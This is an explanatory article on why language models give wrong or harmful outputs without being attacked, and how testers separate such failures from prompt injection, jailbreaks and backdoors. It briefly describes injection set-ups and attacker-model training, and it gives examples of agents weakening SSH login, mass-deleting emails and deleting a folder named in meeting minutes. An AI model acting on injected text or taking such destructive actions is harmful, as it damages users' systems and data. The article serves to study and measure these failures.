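# Why language models give wrong or harmful outputs without being attacked

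## Failures without an attacker, and how to tell them from attacks

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and much office software, sometimes state falsehoods, give harmful replies or take damaging actions even when the user is honest and nobody has tampered with the model or with what it reads. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks for a new account with restricted rights on a computer that people log in to remotely through SSH. The model creates the account and edits the SSH settings, as it must, but it also turns on password login for the whole machine, which makes the machine easier to break into. The researchers had slightly reworded the request while searching for wordings that cause failures, so the case shows that such a failure can happen but not how often it does.

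A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. Software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, in a step called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, including the user's message, any standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and any attached documents. A run is one pass from a prompt to a finished output. Two runs of the same prompt can end differently because sampling involves chance. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a database or a command line. An agent's run covers the whole task, including each page it reads and each command it issues.

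A default failure is a wrong or harmful output or action from an untampered model given benign input. The SSH case is an example. If the agent had read a web page containing a hidden instruction to weaken the login settings, it would have been a case of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads while doing its task. Jailbreaks are not default failures either, because they use prompts crafted to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse.

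Jones and colleagues use a narrower concept, counting only unsafe acts that the agent's written reasoning shows to be deliberate. They exclude slips, such as clicking Delete instead of Save after correctly inferring that the user wanted to keep the file, because they expect more capable models to make fewer of them. "Default failure" covers both deliberate acts and slips, since the user loses the file either way.

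### How often a prompt fails

The failure probability of a prompt x, written p(x), is the share of runs that would fail if someone ran x without end. Everything else stays fixed across runs: the model, its settings, its tools, the rule for deciding which outcomes are failures and, for an agent, the state of the machine at the start. Testers estimate p(x) by running the prompt n times, counting k failures and calculating k/n. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) estimates a success rate for each agent task by running the task several times, scoring each run 1 or 0 and averaging the scores. One minus that rate is an estimate of p(x).

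The default failure rate is the average of p(x) over a stated population of ordinary prompts, with each prompt weighted by its share w(x) of the population:

default failure rate = Σ w(x) · p(x)

A model's failure rate depends heavily on the population of prompts it receives. In an invented example, a model fails in 0.1% of runs on requests to polish an email and in 30% of runs on requests for court rulings on obscure points of law. In an insurance office where 98% of prompts are emails and 2% ask for rulings, the failure rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 0.7%. Among law students who send equal numbers of each, it is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 30%, or about 15%. The students' rate is more than twenty times the office's, although the model and every p(x) are the same. Even in the office, requests for rulings account for 0.6 of the 0.7 percentage points.

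A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, is another population, and usually not the one a given user belongs to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accounts for this in its statistics. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, its framework separates benchmark accuracy, on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. A benchmark full of emails would still give a poor estimate for the law students by either measure, because their questions are not similar enough.

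The rule for what counts as a failure needs the same care, because wrong and harmful are different properties. A wrong birth year for a minor poet harms almost nobody, while a reply that urges a distressed person to stop eating may contain no false statement. For agents, Rabanser and colleagues measure the frequency and severity of violations separately, then multiply them to get risk. An agent that breaks a rule in 8% of tasks with an average severity of 0.25 (on a scale up to 1) has the same risk score, 0.02, as an agent that breaks one in 2% of tasks with severity 1. Few people would consider the two equally bad if the second agent's violations were deleted databases. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide a rare catastrophe.

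An average also hides whether failures are random or systematic. A random failure appears in some runs of a prompt and not in others, while a systematic failure appears in all or nearly all of them. For example, Model A might always fail on one of ten equally common prompts and never on the others, while Model B fails on each of the ten in a tenth of runs. Both have a default failure rate of 10%. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish such models with a consistency score, which is the average over tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the success rate on a task. Model A scores 1, because every s is 0 or 1, and Model B scores 0.64. Repeating a prompt will often reveal a failure in Model B, since the second answer will probably differ from the first. Model A will fail the same way again, and a user may take the agreement for confirmation. However, a developer who finds Model A's bad prompt knows what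 to repair.

### Three categories of risk, and a dispute about the third

Much official thinking about the safety of agents starts from attackers. In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which appeared on 8 January, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, asked developers and researchers how to secure agents. It sorted the risks that come from the models inside agents into three categories:

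1. Adversarial attacks. These can strike while a model is in use, as prompt injection does, or during training, when an attacker corrupts the data (data poisoning).
2. Backdoors that someone has intentionally placed in a model.
3. Behaviour of uncompromised models that "may nonetheless pose a threat to confidentiality, availability, or integrity".

If an agent's default failures fit any of CAISI's categories, they fit the third. But CAISI's examples there are models that engage in specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal while missing its point, or that otherwise pursue misaligned objectives. A reader could easily conclude from these examples that an uncompromised model endangers a system only when it pursues the wrong objective. The request also covers only agents that make lasting changes outside themselves, so it excludes default failures such as a chatbot merely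 stating a falsehood.

In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), five researchers contest the narrow reading. Drawing on tests of 14 models, they argue that agents "need not be misaligned" to threaten the systems they work on, because behaving differently from one run to the next is enough. Their example is an airline's customer service agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two. Nobody has attacked the agent and it has no hidden aim, but the airline's refund policy in effect changes from run to run. In the terms used here, the estimate of p(x) is 40% if the customer is owed the refund and 60% if not.

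The Princeton researchers compare this with a car-safety standard, ISO/PAS 21448 (safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF), which covers cases where every component works as designed but the system is still unsafe. An emergency brake whose camera meets its specification but misses a pedestrian in low sun would be an example. The comparison suits sampling well. If a model gives a bad token a probability of 2%, software that picks it in 2% of runs is working as intended, and there is no defective part to find. The comparison is weaker in that a car maker can write down what a brake is for, but nobody has a full specification of what a general-purpose model should do. "As designed" is therefore a looser standard for models than for brakes.

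Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, made a related complaint in its reply to CAISI. NIST's guidance on incidents defines a cybersecurity incident as something that happens "without lawful authority" and endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability. An agent that uses the access its user granted arguably has lawful authority, whatever it then does. Anthropic also notes that all seven sample incidents in the guidance begin with "an attacker". The SSH case might not count as an incident under a strict reading of the guidance.

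Most of the other replies concentrated on attackers, as the Princeton researchers had predicted. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 of them for the Technology Policy Institute and found a consensus that prompt injection through outside content was the top threat, although Microsoft joined Anthropic in objecting to the incident definitions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body, raises both concerns in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). It acknowledges that agents can produce different outputs from the same inputs and asks for repeatable ways to measure reliability, but it also names prompt injection as a core driver of unintended and harmful actions. A tally of replies is evidence of what worries the respondents, several of whom sell defences against attackers, but not of how often attacks or default failures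 occur.

### Cases that are hard to place

Suppose someone asks a model outright how to poison a neighbour's dog, and the model explains. Nobody tampered with the model or crafted a jailbreak, but the input is hardly benign. Jones and colleagues exclude explicit harmful requests from their definition, and CAISI likewise told respondents that it was not seeking comments on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. Such requests are best treated as a separate population. The dog-poisoning prompt has a p(x) like any other, but the average over plainly harmful requests measures how well the model's training to refuse holds up, so it should stay out of the default failure rate. Testers have to classify requests by content because they cannot see motives. A worried owner who asks which foods are poisonous to dogs has sent an ordinary prompt, so a reply that lists a poisonous food as safe is a default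 failure.

Ambiguous instructions can make it unclear whether a model has failed. In Anthropic's example, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user meant only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. If the mailbox holds 400 emails from last month and 300 from that person, with 20 in both groups, the agent deletes 680 emails instead of 20. No attacker was involved, so if this is a failure, it is a default failure. Whether it is a failure is less clear than Anthropic suggests, because the literal sense of the instruction favours the larger deletion. Jones and colleagues argue that users cannot be expected to close every such gap, since a complete instruction would have to list every constraint and expectation in advance. That seems right, so the tester has to settle the intended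 meaning before the first run. Otherwise, if the agent interprets the sentence the same way every time, p(x) could be 0 or 1 depending on which meaning the tester picks. The tester also has to decide in advance whether asking the user to clarify counts as a success.

The third case looks most like an attack. An agent is asked to summarise the minutes of a meeting, which include a manager's instruction to a colleague to "delete the old customer folder before Friday". The agent deletes the folder. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains why this can happen. An operating system can mark regions of memory as data and refuse to execute anything stored there. A language model receives data and instructions in one stream of text and cannot reliably separate them. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, but the manager meant no harm and was not addressing the agent,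 so the deletion is a default failure.

The classification therefore depends on who put the text there and why, and the agent's behaviour alone may not reveal either. Anthropic gives an example with a longer delay, in which an agent keeps notes for later sessions. The agent can save a mistaken inference and treat it as settled from then on, or an attacker can plant a falsehood in the notes. The two cases look alike when the agent acts on the note. A failure is not necessarily a default failure just because the user is honest. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) uses tests in which the user's instructions are entirely benign and the harmful content is in the environment, so these are tests of attacks.

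### Running the task with and without the malicious content

A tester who controls the input can separate the two sources of failure by running the same tasks with and without the malicious content. If 12% of runs fail with it and 3% fail without it (invented figures), the attack accounts for 9 percentage points and the other 3 are the default failure rate. The tasks, model, settings and failure rule must be the same in both sets of runs. It is better to replace the malicious passage with harmless text of similar length than to cut it, because cutting it also changes the prompt in other ways, such as its length. The harmless line in the minutes would stay in both versions.

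Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report real figures of this kind in *AdvSim2Real*. They gave a small agent 150 form-filling tasks on web pages simulated by another language model. A judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output, decided whether each task was complete. The untrained agent failed in about 25% of runs on clean pages. When an attacking model could plant one instruction per run, the agent failed in about 52%. The attack accounts for about 27 percentage points, so nearly half of the failures under attack would have happened anyway.

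Both parts of that split depend on the set-up. With a stronger attacker, the large model Kimi-K3, failures rose to 77%, of which the attack accounted for 52 points and the default part was still 25. The default part also rose, to about 74% of runs with the same agent, when Hashmi and colleagues ran the clean tasks in a real browser and checked the submitted forms mechanically. This was partly because the browser rejected malformed actions that the simulation had accepted.

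The subtraction works on rates and does not identify which individual failures the attacker caused. Hashmi and colleagues matched 9,449 pairs of runs, pooled over seven versions of their agent, with one clean and one attacked run in each pair:

| Clean run | Attacked run | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | 48.9% |
| fails | fails | 16.6% |
| succeeds | fails | 29.1% |
| fails | succeeds | 5.5% |

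The last row looks odd, since an attack should not help the agent succeed. Hashmi and colleagues read it as the effect of chance between runs. Chance must also turn some successes into failures, so attributing the whole 29.1% to the attack would overstate its effect. The difference between the two failure rates, 45.7% and 22.1%, is 23.6 points, which is also 29.1 minus 5.5. The same issue affects how they train their attacking model. They reward it only when a run that had succeeded fails after the injection, so it gets no reward for tasks the agent fails without an attack. But the replayed run does not reproduce all of the original randomness, so the model can still be rewarded for some failures caused by chance.

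Published attack figures sometimes include failures that would have happened without an attack. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely known test of prompt injection, reports the share of tasks an agent solves with no attack present, and the remaining share is a default failure rate for its tasks. It also reports the share solved correctly under attack, and sometimes gives the remainder as the "untargeted attack success rate". In the invented example, that rate would be 12%, including the 3 points that need no attacker. This problem affects *AgentDojo*'s targeted rate much less, because it counts only cases where the agent meets the attacker's specific goal, which an agent will seldom do by accident.

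Removing the trick from a jailbreak leaves a plain harmful request, so the failures that remain measure weak refusal, not how the model handles ordinary prompts. A backdoor is in the model itself, so removing the trick from the prompt is not enough. The comparison needs a copy of the model from before the tampering, which a tester outside the company may be unable to get.

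## How choosing tokens by chance produces errors

A model that no one has tampered with produces wrong answers by the same procedure as right ones. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list that typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. That token is added to the input, and the model scores the vocabulary again. This repeats until the draw produces a special token that marks the end of the output, or the text reaches a length limit.

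The conversion formula is softmax. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where exp is the exponential function, the sum covers the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the leading tokens take more of the probability. A high temperature narrows the gaps and flattens the probabilities. Nobody can divide by zero, so software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time, which is greedy decoding.

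Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. A stronger model gives "Canberra" a score of 3, "Sydney" 1 and "Melbourne" 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 23.8, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The model names the wrong city in 15.6% of runs even though its top choice is right. A weaker model swaps the scores for "Sydney" and "Canberra", so its top choice is wrong.

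| Temperature | Token with score 3 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 | Stronger model's errors | Weaker model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 15.6% | 88.6% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% | 37.1% | 76.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the stronger model's error rate from 15.6% to 2.0% but raises the weaker model's from 88.6% to 98.2%. Temperature changes how often a model picks its most likely token, and that token may be wrong because of how the model was trained. At temperature zero, the stronger model no longer makes random errors, while the weaker model makes the same error every time.

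Lowering the temperature is still likely to reduce errors if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn out true. Imagine many questions with these same three probabilities, where the leading token is right 84.4% of the time, the next 11.4% and the last 4.2%. Greedy decoding is then right 84.4% of the time. Sampling at temperature 1 is right only when the sampled token is the correct one, which has a probability of 0.844² + 0.114² + 0.042², or about 72.7%. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) includes a proof that greedy decoding is optimal in one case, and reports that it beat sampling in tests on questions about images. However, the calculation covers only one token choice, and most answers need hundreds.

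### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, including tokens that make no sense in the context. Each of these tokens may have a negligible probability, but there are many of them. If 50,000 unsuitable tokens had an average probability of 0.00002% each, one of them would be chosen 1% of the time, or about three times in a 300-token answer.

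Most software can therefore discard the least likely tokens before the draw, which is called truncation. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) describes the common methods. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, the stronger model's "Canberra" is not enough alone at 84.4%, but "Canberra" and "Sydney" together reach 95.8%, so top-p drops "Melbourne". "Canberra" then rises to 88.1% and "Sydney" to 11.9%. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the largest one. At the usual fraction of 0.05, the cutoff here is 4.22%, so min-p also drops "Melbourne", which has a probability of 4.20%.

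In this example, truncation removes the least likely error but raises the frequency of the more likely one, "Sydney", from 11.4% to 11.9%. Truncation can also remove the correct answer. A model that ranked "Canberra" last would answer correctly in 4.2% of runs without truncation and in none with it.

The order in which software applies temperature and truncation can also affect the output. If it applies a temperature of 0.5 first, "Canberra" has 98.0% of the probability, so top-p at 0.9 discards every other token and the result is the same as greedy decoding. If it truncates first, "Sydney" remains possible, with a probability of 1.8%. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on one's own computer, truncates first by default. In La Rosa's tests, the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

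### Temperature and accuracy in experiments

Real questions show much the same split as the stronger and weaker models in the example. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four open models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Almost every question fitted one of two patterns. Either the model always succeeded at temperature zero and did worse as the temperature rose, or it always failed at zero, improved up to a single best temperature and then declined.

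The three-token example doesn't show the later decline, because the weaker model's chance of "Canberra" keeps climbing towards a third. In a full vocabulary, thousands of useless tokens also gain probability, and the right one eventually becomes unlikely. Orly and colleagues also found many easy questions that were answered wrongly at temperature zero but most accurately just above it, so a little randomness was enough to avoid the wrong answer. The lowest temperature they measured was 0.075. They inferred the values at zero by reasoning that a model without randomness must either always succeed or always fail.

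A test average mixes questions of both kinds, so the gains and losses from changing the temperature can cancel. This may be why several recent tests found almost no effect. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 knowledge questions with four open models, and the share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), GPT 5.4 judged the quality of written engineering requirements at five temperatures from 0 to 1, and its median accuracy stayed between 64% and 66%. Averages would also barely change if the models put nearly all their probability on one answer to each question, and we can't tell from these averages which explanation is correct.

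*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on mechanical engineering tasks at temperatures from 0 to 1. The accuracy of two Gemma 4 models hardly changed, but the other four were less accurate at higher temperatures when they answered without reasoning first. Ministral-3's accuracy fell the most, from 54% to 42%.

La Rosa tested 13 open models on grade-school mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The usual defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10. In those six, the share of outputs that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, but the models did not give more wrong answers. In a sample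 labelled by a judge model, every output from Llama-3.1-8B that hit the limit at 1.3 had degenerated into incoherent text. Users can see that kind of failure more easily than an error in a fluent answer, such as the one that names Sydney.

At temperature 1.3, the best truncation method brought each collapsing model back to within six points of its accuracy at 0.7. On models that held their accuracy, no method beat plain sampling by more than 3.3 points at 0.7 or 1.0. Later training also matters. Hermes-3 has the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B but was trained differently afterward, and it lost 19 points where Llama lost 38. These losses are rough estimates because La Rosa used only 50 questions per test and models of at most 12 billion parameters.

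At very low temperatures, models can get stuck repeating themselves, especially when they write out long reasoning. Once a greedy model starts to repeat a passage, the same continuation may be the most probable one each time, and no random draw will break the loop. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, scored 61.7% with greedy decoding and 73.3% at temperature 0.6, because greedy runs easily looped or hit the length limit. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a heavily compressed version of Qwen3-32B. With greedy decoding, it looped in 28.8% of runs and had 60.6% accuracy. At 0.6, it looped in 18.0% of runs and had 65.0% accuracy. A little randomness will not repair a model that compression has damaged badly. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed in the same way scored only 16–17% at both settings, and nearly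 all its runs looped or hit the limit.

### How one token commits the rest of an answer

Each chosen token becomes input for every later step, so a bad one can affect everything after it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 then available 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, and ChatGPT about 98%. Zhang and colleagues argue that neither model could work out such an answer in the single step before the first token, but the explanation that followed had to fit that token.

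For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. When asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly answered that it does not. Plausible falsehoods stated as fact, like these factors, are called hallucinations. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 and ChatGPT their own false supporting claims in a new session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its claims and ChatGPT 67%. They used the term snowballing for an early error that leads to further errors the model would not otherwise make.

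These runs used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause the errors, and error rates stayed about as high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. A wrong first token does the same damage whether it was sampled by chance or chosen as the most probable. Greedy decoding repeats that token in every run, while sampling may produce it in only some. GPT-4's overall accuracy of 16.6% is a poor guide to its accuracy in ordinary use, because every question within a set had the same correct answer. A model that habitually answered "No" to questions about primes would fail almost all of them.

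Snowballing also appears in long factual answers from newer open models. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked each claim in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely (about 50% versus 29%).

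A difficult passage could produce the same pattern without snowballing, since neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure matter. Chakrabarti therefore intervened while the models were writing. Where a model's probabilities differed sharply from a stronger model's, the intervention damped the tokens on which the disagreement was unusually far from its average. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% across six models. This is better evidence that errors cause further errors, but some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge, because its probabilities helped determine which tokens to damp. The paper's title also makes large models sound worse than they are. On one test, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75.2% in the largest. The ratio of the error rate after an unsupported claim to the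 rate after a supported one rises with size because larger models make far fewer errors after supported claims, while their errors after unsupported ones fall more slowly.

The obvious remedy is to have the model write out its working before it answers. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their questions, the models solved all the senator questions and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim in the working. Developers use reinforcement learning that rewards correct results to train later reasoning models, also called thinking models, to write long working before they answer.

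Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether such models still build on their own mistakes. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. To separate the effect of past mistakes from that of a long conversation, they rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. With thinking switched off, models did worse at turn 100 the more errors the history contained, even those with over 200 billion parameters. With thinking switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

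Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to favor getting the result right over continuing a pattern. The software also deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Removing earlier history also helped models that don't use thinking, which supports the second explanation. Removing history is harder when later work depends on earlier work, as in a contract or a long program. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites this result alongside a 2025 finding that models that go wrong in a conversation do not recover.

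### The argument that long answers must fail

If every token can spoil an answer, long answers look hopeless. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put this as a formula. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time. LeCun, then at Meta, concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

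Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains that a sufficiently expressive next-token predictor can represent any distribution over whole answers, including one with no wrong answers. Producing text token by token therefore does not by itself make errors inevitable. The compounding comes from small errors in the probabilities that real models assign to tokens.

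Errors are clearly not independent, and one reason is snowballing, where one error leads to others. Suppose a model writes ten-sentence answers and 10% of all its sentences are false. If the errors were independent, about 35% of answers (0.9¹⁰) would have no errors. If every false sentence fell in the same tenth of the answers, 90% would have no errors. Snowballing makes bad answers worse, but it also means that a formula that applies the average error rate to each sentence independently will underestimate the number of answers without errors.

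The formula can also underestimate errors. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B without thinking had near-perfect accuracy on the first step, yet within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half its tasks. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result. Errors became more frequent as the task went on, so a prediction using e measured on the first turn would have been far too optimistic.

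Many tokens also have little bearing on whether an answer is right. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate key tokens, such as facts and logical connectives, from tokens that grammar and the surrounding text largely settle. With k key tokens among n, they propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of key tokens and of the rest. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the others never matter, it is correct about 40% of the time instead of 0.004%.

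This is a large improvement, but the decline is still exponential if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it grows more slowly or levels off. The 9% figure does not support that assumption, because a constant 9% share means that the number of key tokens does grow in proportion to length. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one test, so their formula shows how LeCun's could fail but does not establish how accuracy falls with length.

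The assumption that models never recover is the weakest of the three. Software does not normally delete a token once the model has produced it, so *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes early errors as impossible to roll back. But a model can write "that is wrong" and continue from there, and its final answer may still be correct. Miranda suggests modelling this as a process with two states, on track and off track. If a model that is on track has a 1% chance of going off at each step, and one that is off track has a 10% chance of returning (invented figures), the probability of being on track levels off at about 91%, however long the text becomes.

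How often models correct their own errors depends on the task. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed errors in models' own output and tested whether the models corrected them when answering without thinking first. Four large models scored between 82% and 98% on very simple tasks, but only between 24% and 58% on grade-school mathematics. An agent may also notice an error too late to undo it. A model can correct a wrong city name in its next sentence, but an agent may be unable to restore a folder it has deleted.

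Even where the formula fits, it sets no fixed limit on task length, because halving the error rate e roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate. When Sinha and colleagues asked thinking models to carry out many steps in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in every 10,000 steps. These were 2025 models on a simple task, so the results are weak evidence of how far a current agent can go on real work.

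### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

The same prompt often gives different outputs even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this variation to rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits. With three significant digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

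A model's scores come from a great many such sums. The order of addition varies with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together and depends on how many other people are using the service. To keep the processor busy, the software divides its sums differently for different batch sizes, and this slightly alters the scores. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because thousands of processor cores finish in an unpredictable sequence. But when the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical every time.

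A slight change matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny rounding difference can make "butter" the more likely token, and the rest of the recipe then follows from that ingredient instead.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was not an error.

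The lab fixed this by rewriting the routines that do the sums so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for serving models, adopted the approach.

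Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee repeatable results. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, GPT 5.4 missed between 50% and 80% of the faults in a set of requirements at temperature zero, depending on the run, and the range was the same at temperature 1. The test does not identify the cause of this variation.

Repeatable output can still be wrong. With the fix in place and greedy decoding, each prompt either always fails or never fails, and the weaker model in the earlier example answers "Sydney" every time. Joshi and colleagues object to identical outputs as a general goal, partly because a single fixed answer doesn't show the alternatives to which the model gave substantial probability. Their objection is strongest for testing. A developer who checks the stronger model once with greedy decoding sees "Canberra" and may conclude that the model reliably gets the capital of Australia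 right, but a service that runs the same model at temperature 1 will give the wrong city to about one user in six.

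## Why models trained on true text still state falsehoods

Sampling explains why a model occasionally outputs a wrong answer that has a small probability, but not why the model gives that answer any probability at all. One reason is false training text, since models repeat misconceptions that are common online. However, mathematical results show that training only on true text would not prevent wrong answers.

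These results concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers adjust a model to predict the next token of a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not learned to behave as an assistant. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, turns it into the kind of model people use. Researchers have proved that base models state falsehoods under certain conditions. Their explanation of why post-training leaves many falsehoods in place is an argument about incentives, which is easier to dispute than a proof.

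### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) studies arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from anything else in the training text. Its example is a sentence about a woman named Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can reasonably suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because people often write that. But a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences about people's lunches will mostly write false ones, because nearly all the lunches it could describe never took place.

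To turn this into a rate, Kalai and Vempala needed to know how often people state facts that are missing from the training text. Nobody can count these facts directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose someone removes one statement at random from the training text and looks for it in the rest. They will find it unless it appeared only once. The share of statements that appear once is therefore a good estimate of how often the next statement from the same source would be new.

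*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this to birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The 20% is a share of statements, not people. Suppose the text contains 1,000 birthday statements, 800 about ten celebrities and 200 about people who each appear once. Those 200 people are about 95% of everyone mentioned but account for only 20% of the statements.

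If questions then arrive in the same proportions as statements, about 20% will be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. Writers who mention a birthday usually state the date, so a model imitating them will too, and a blind guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. This 20% default failure rate applies to this mix of questions, and users who ask mainly about obscure people would see a higher rate.

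Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ S − M − 300 · F/H − 7/√n

S is the share of training statements that appear only once, M is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of true facts of a given kind, H is the number of plausible falsehoods of that kind, and n is the number of training documents. A model is calibrated here if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in the source text. A model that gives only celebrities' birthdays can avoid errors, but the bound does not rule it out because it is badly miscalibrated, since it never produces the other 20% of statements.

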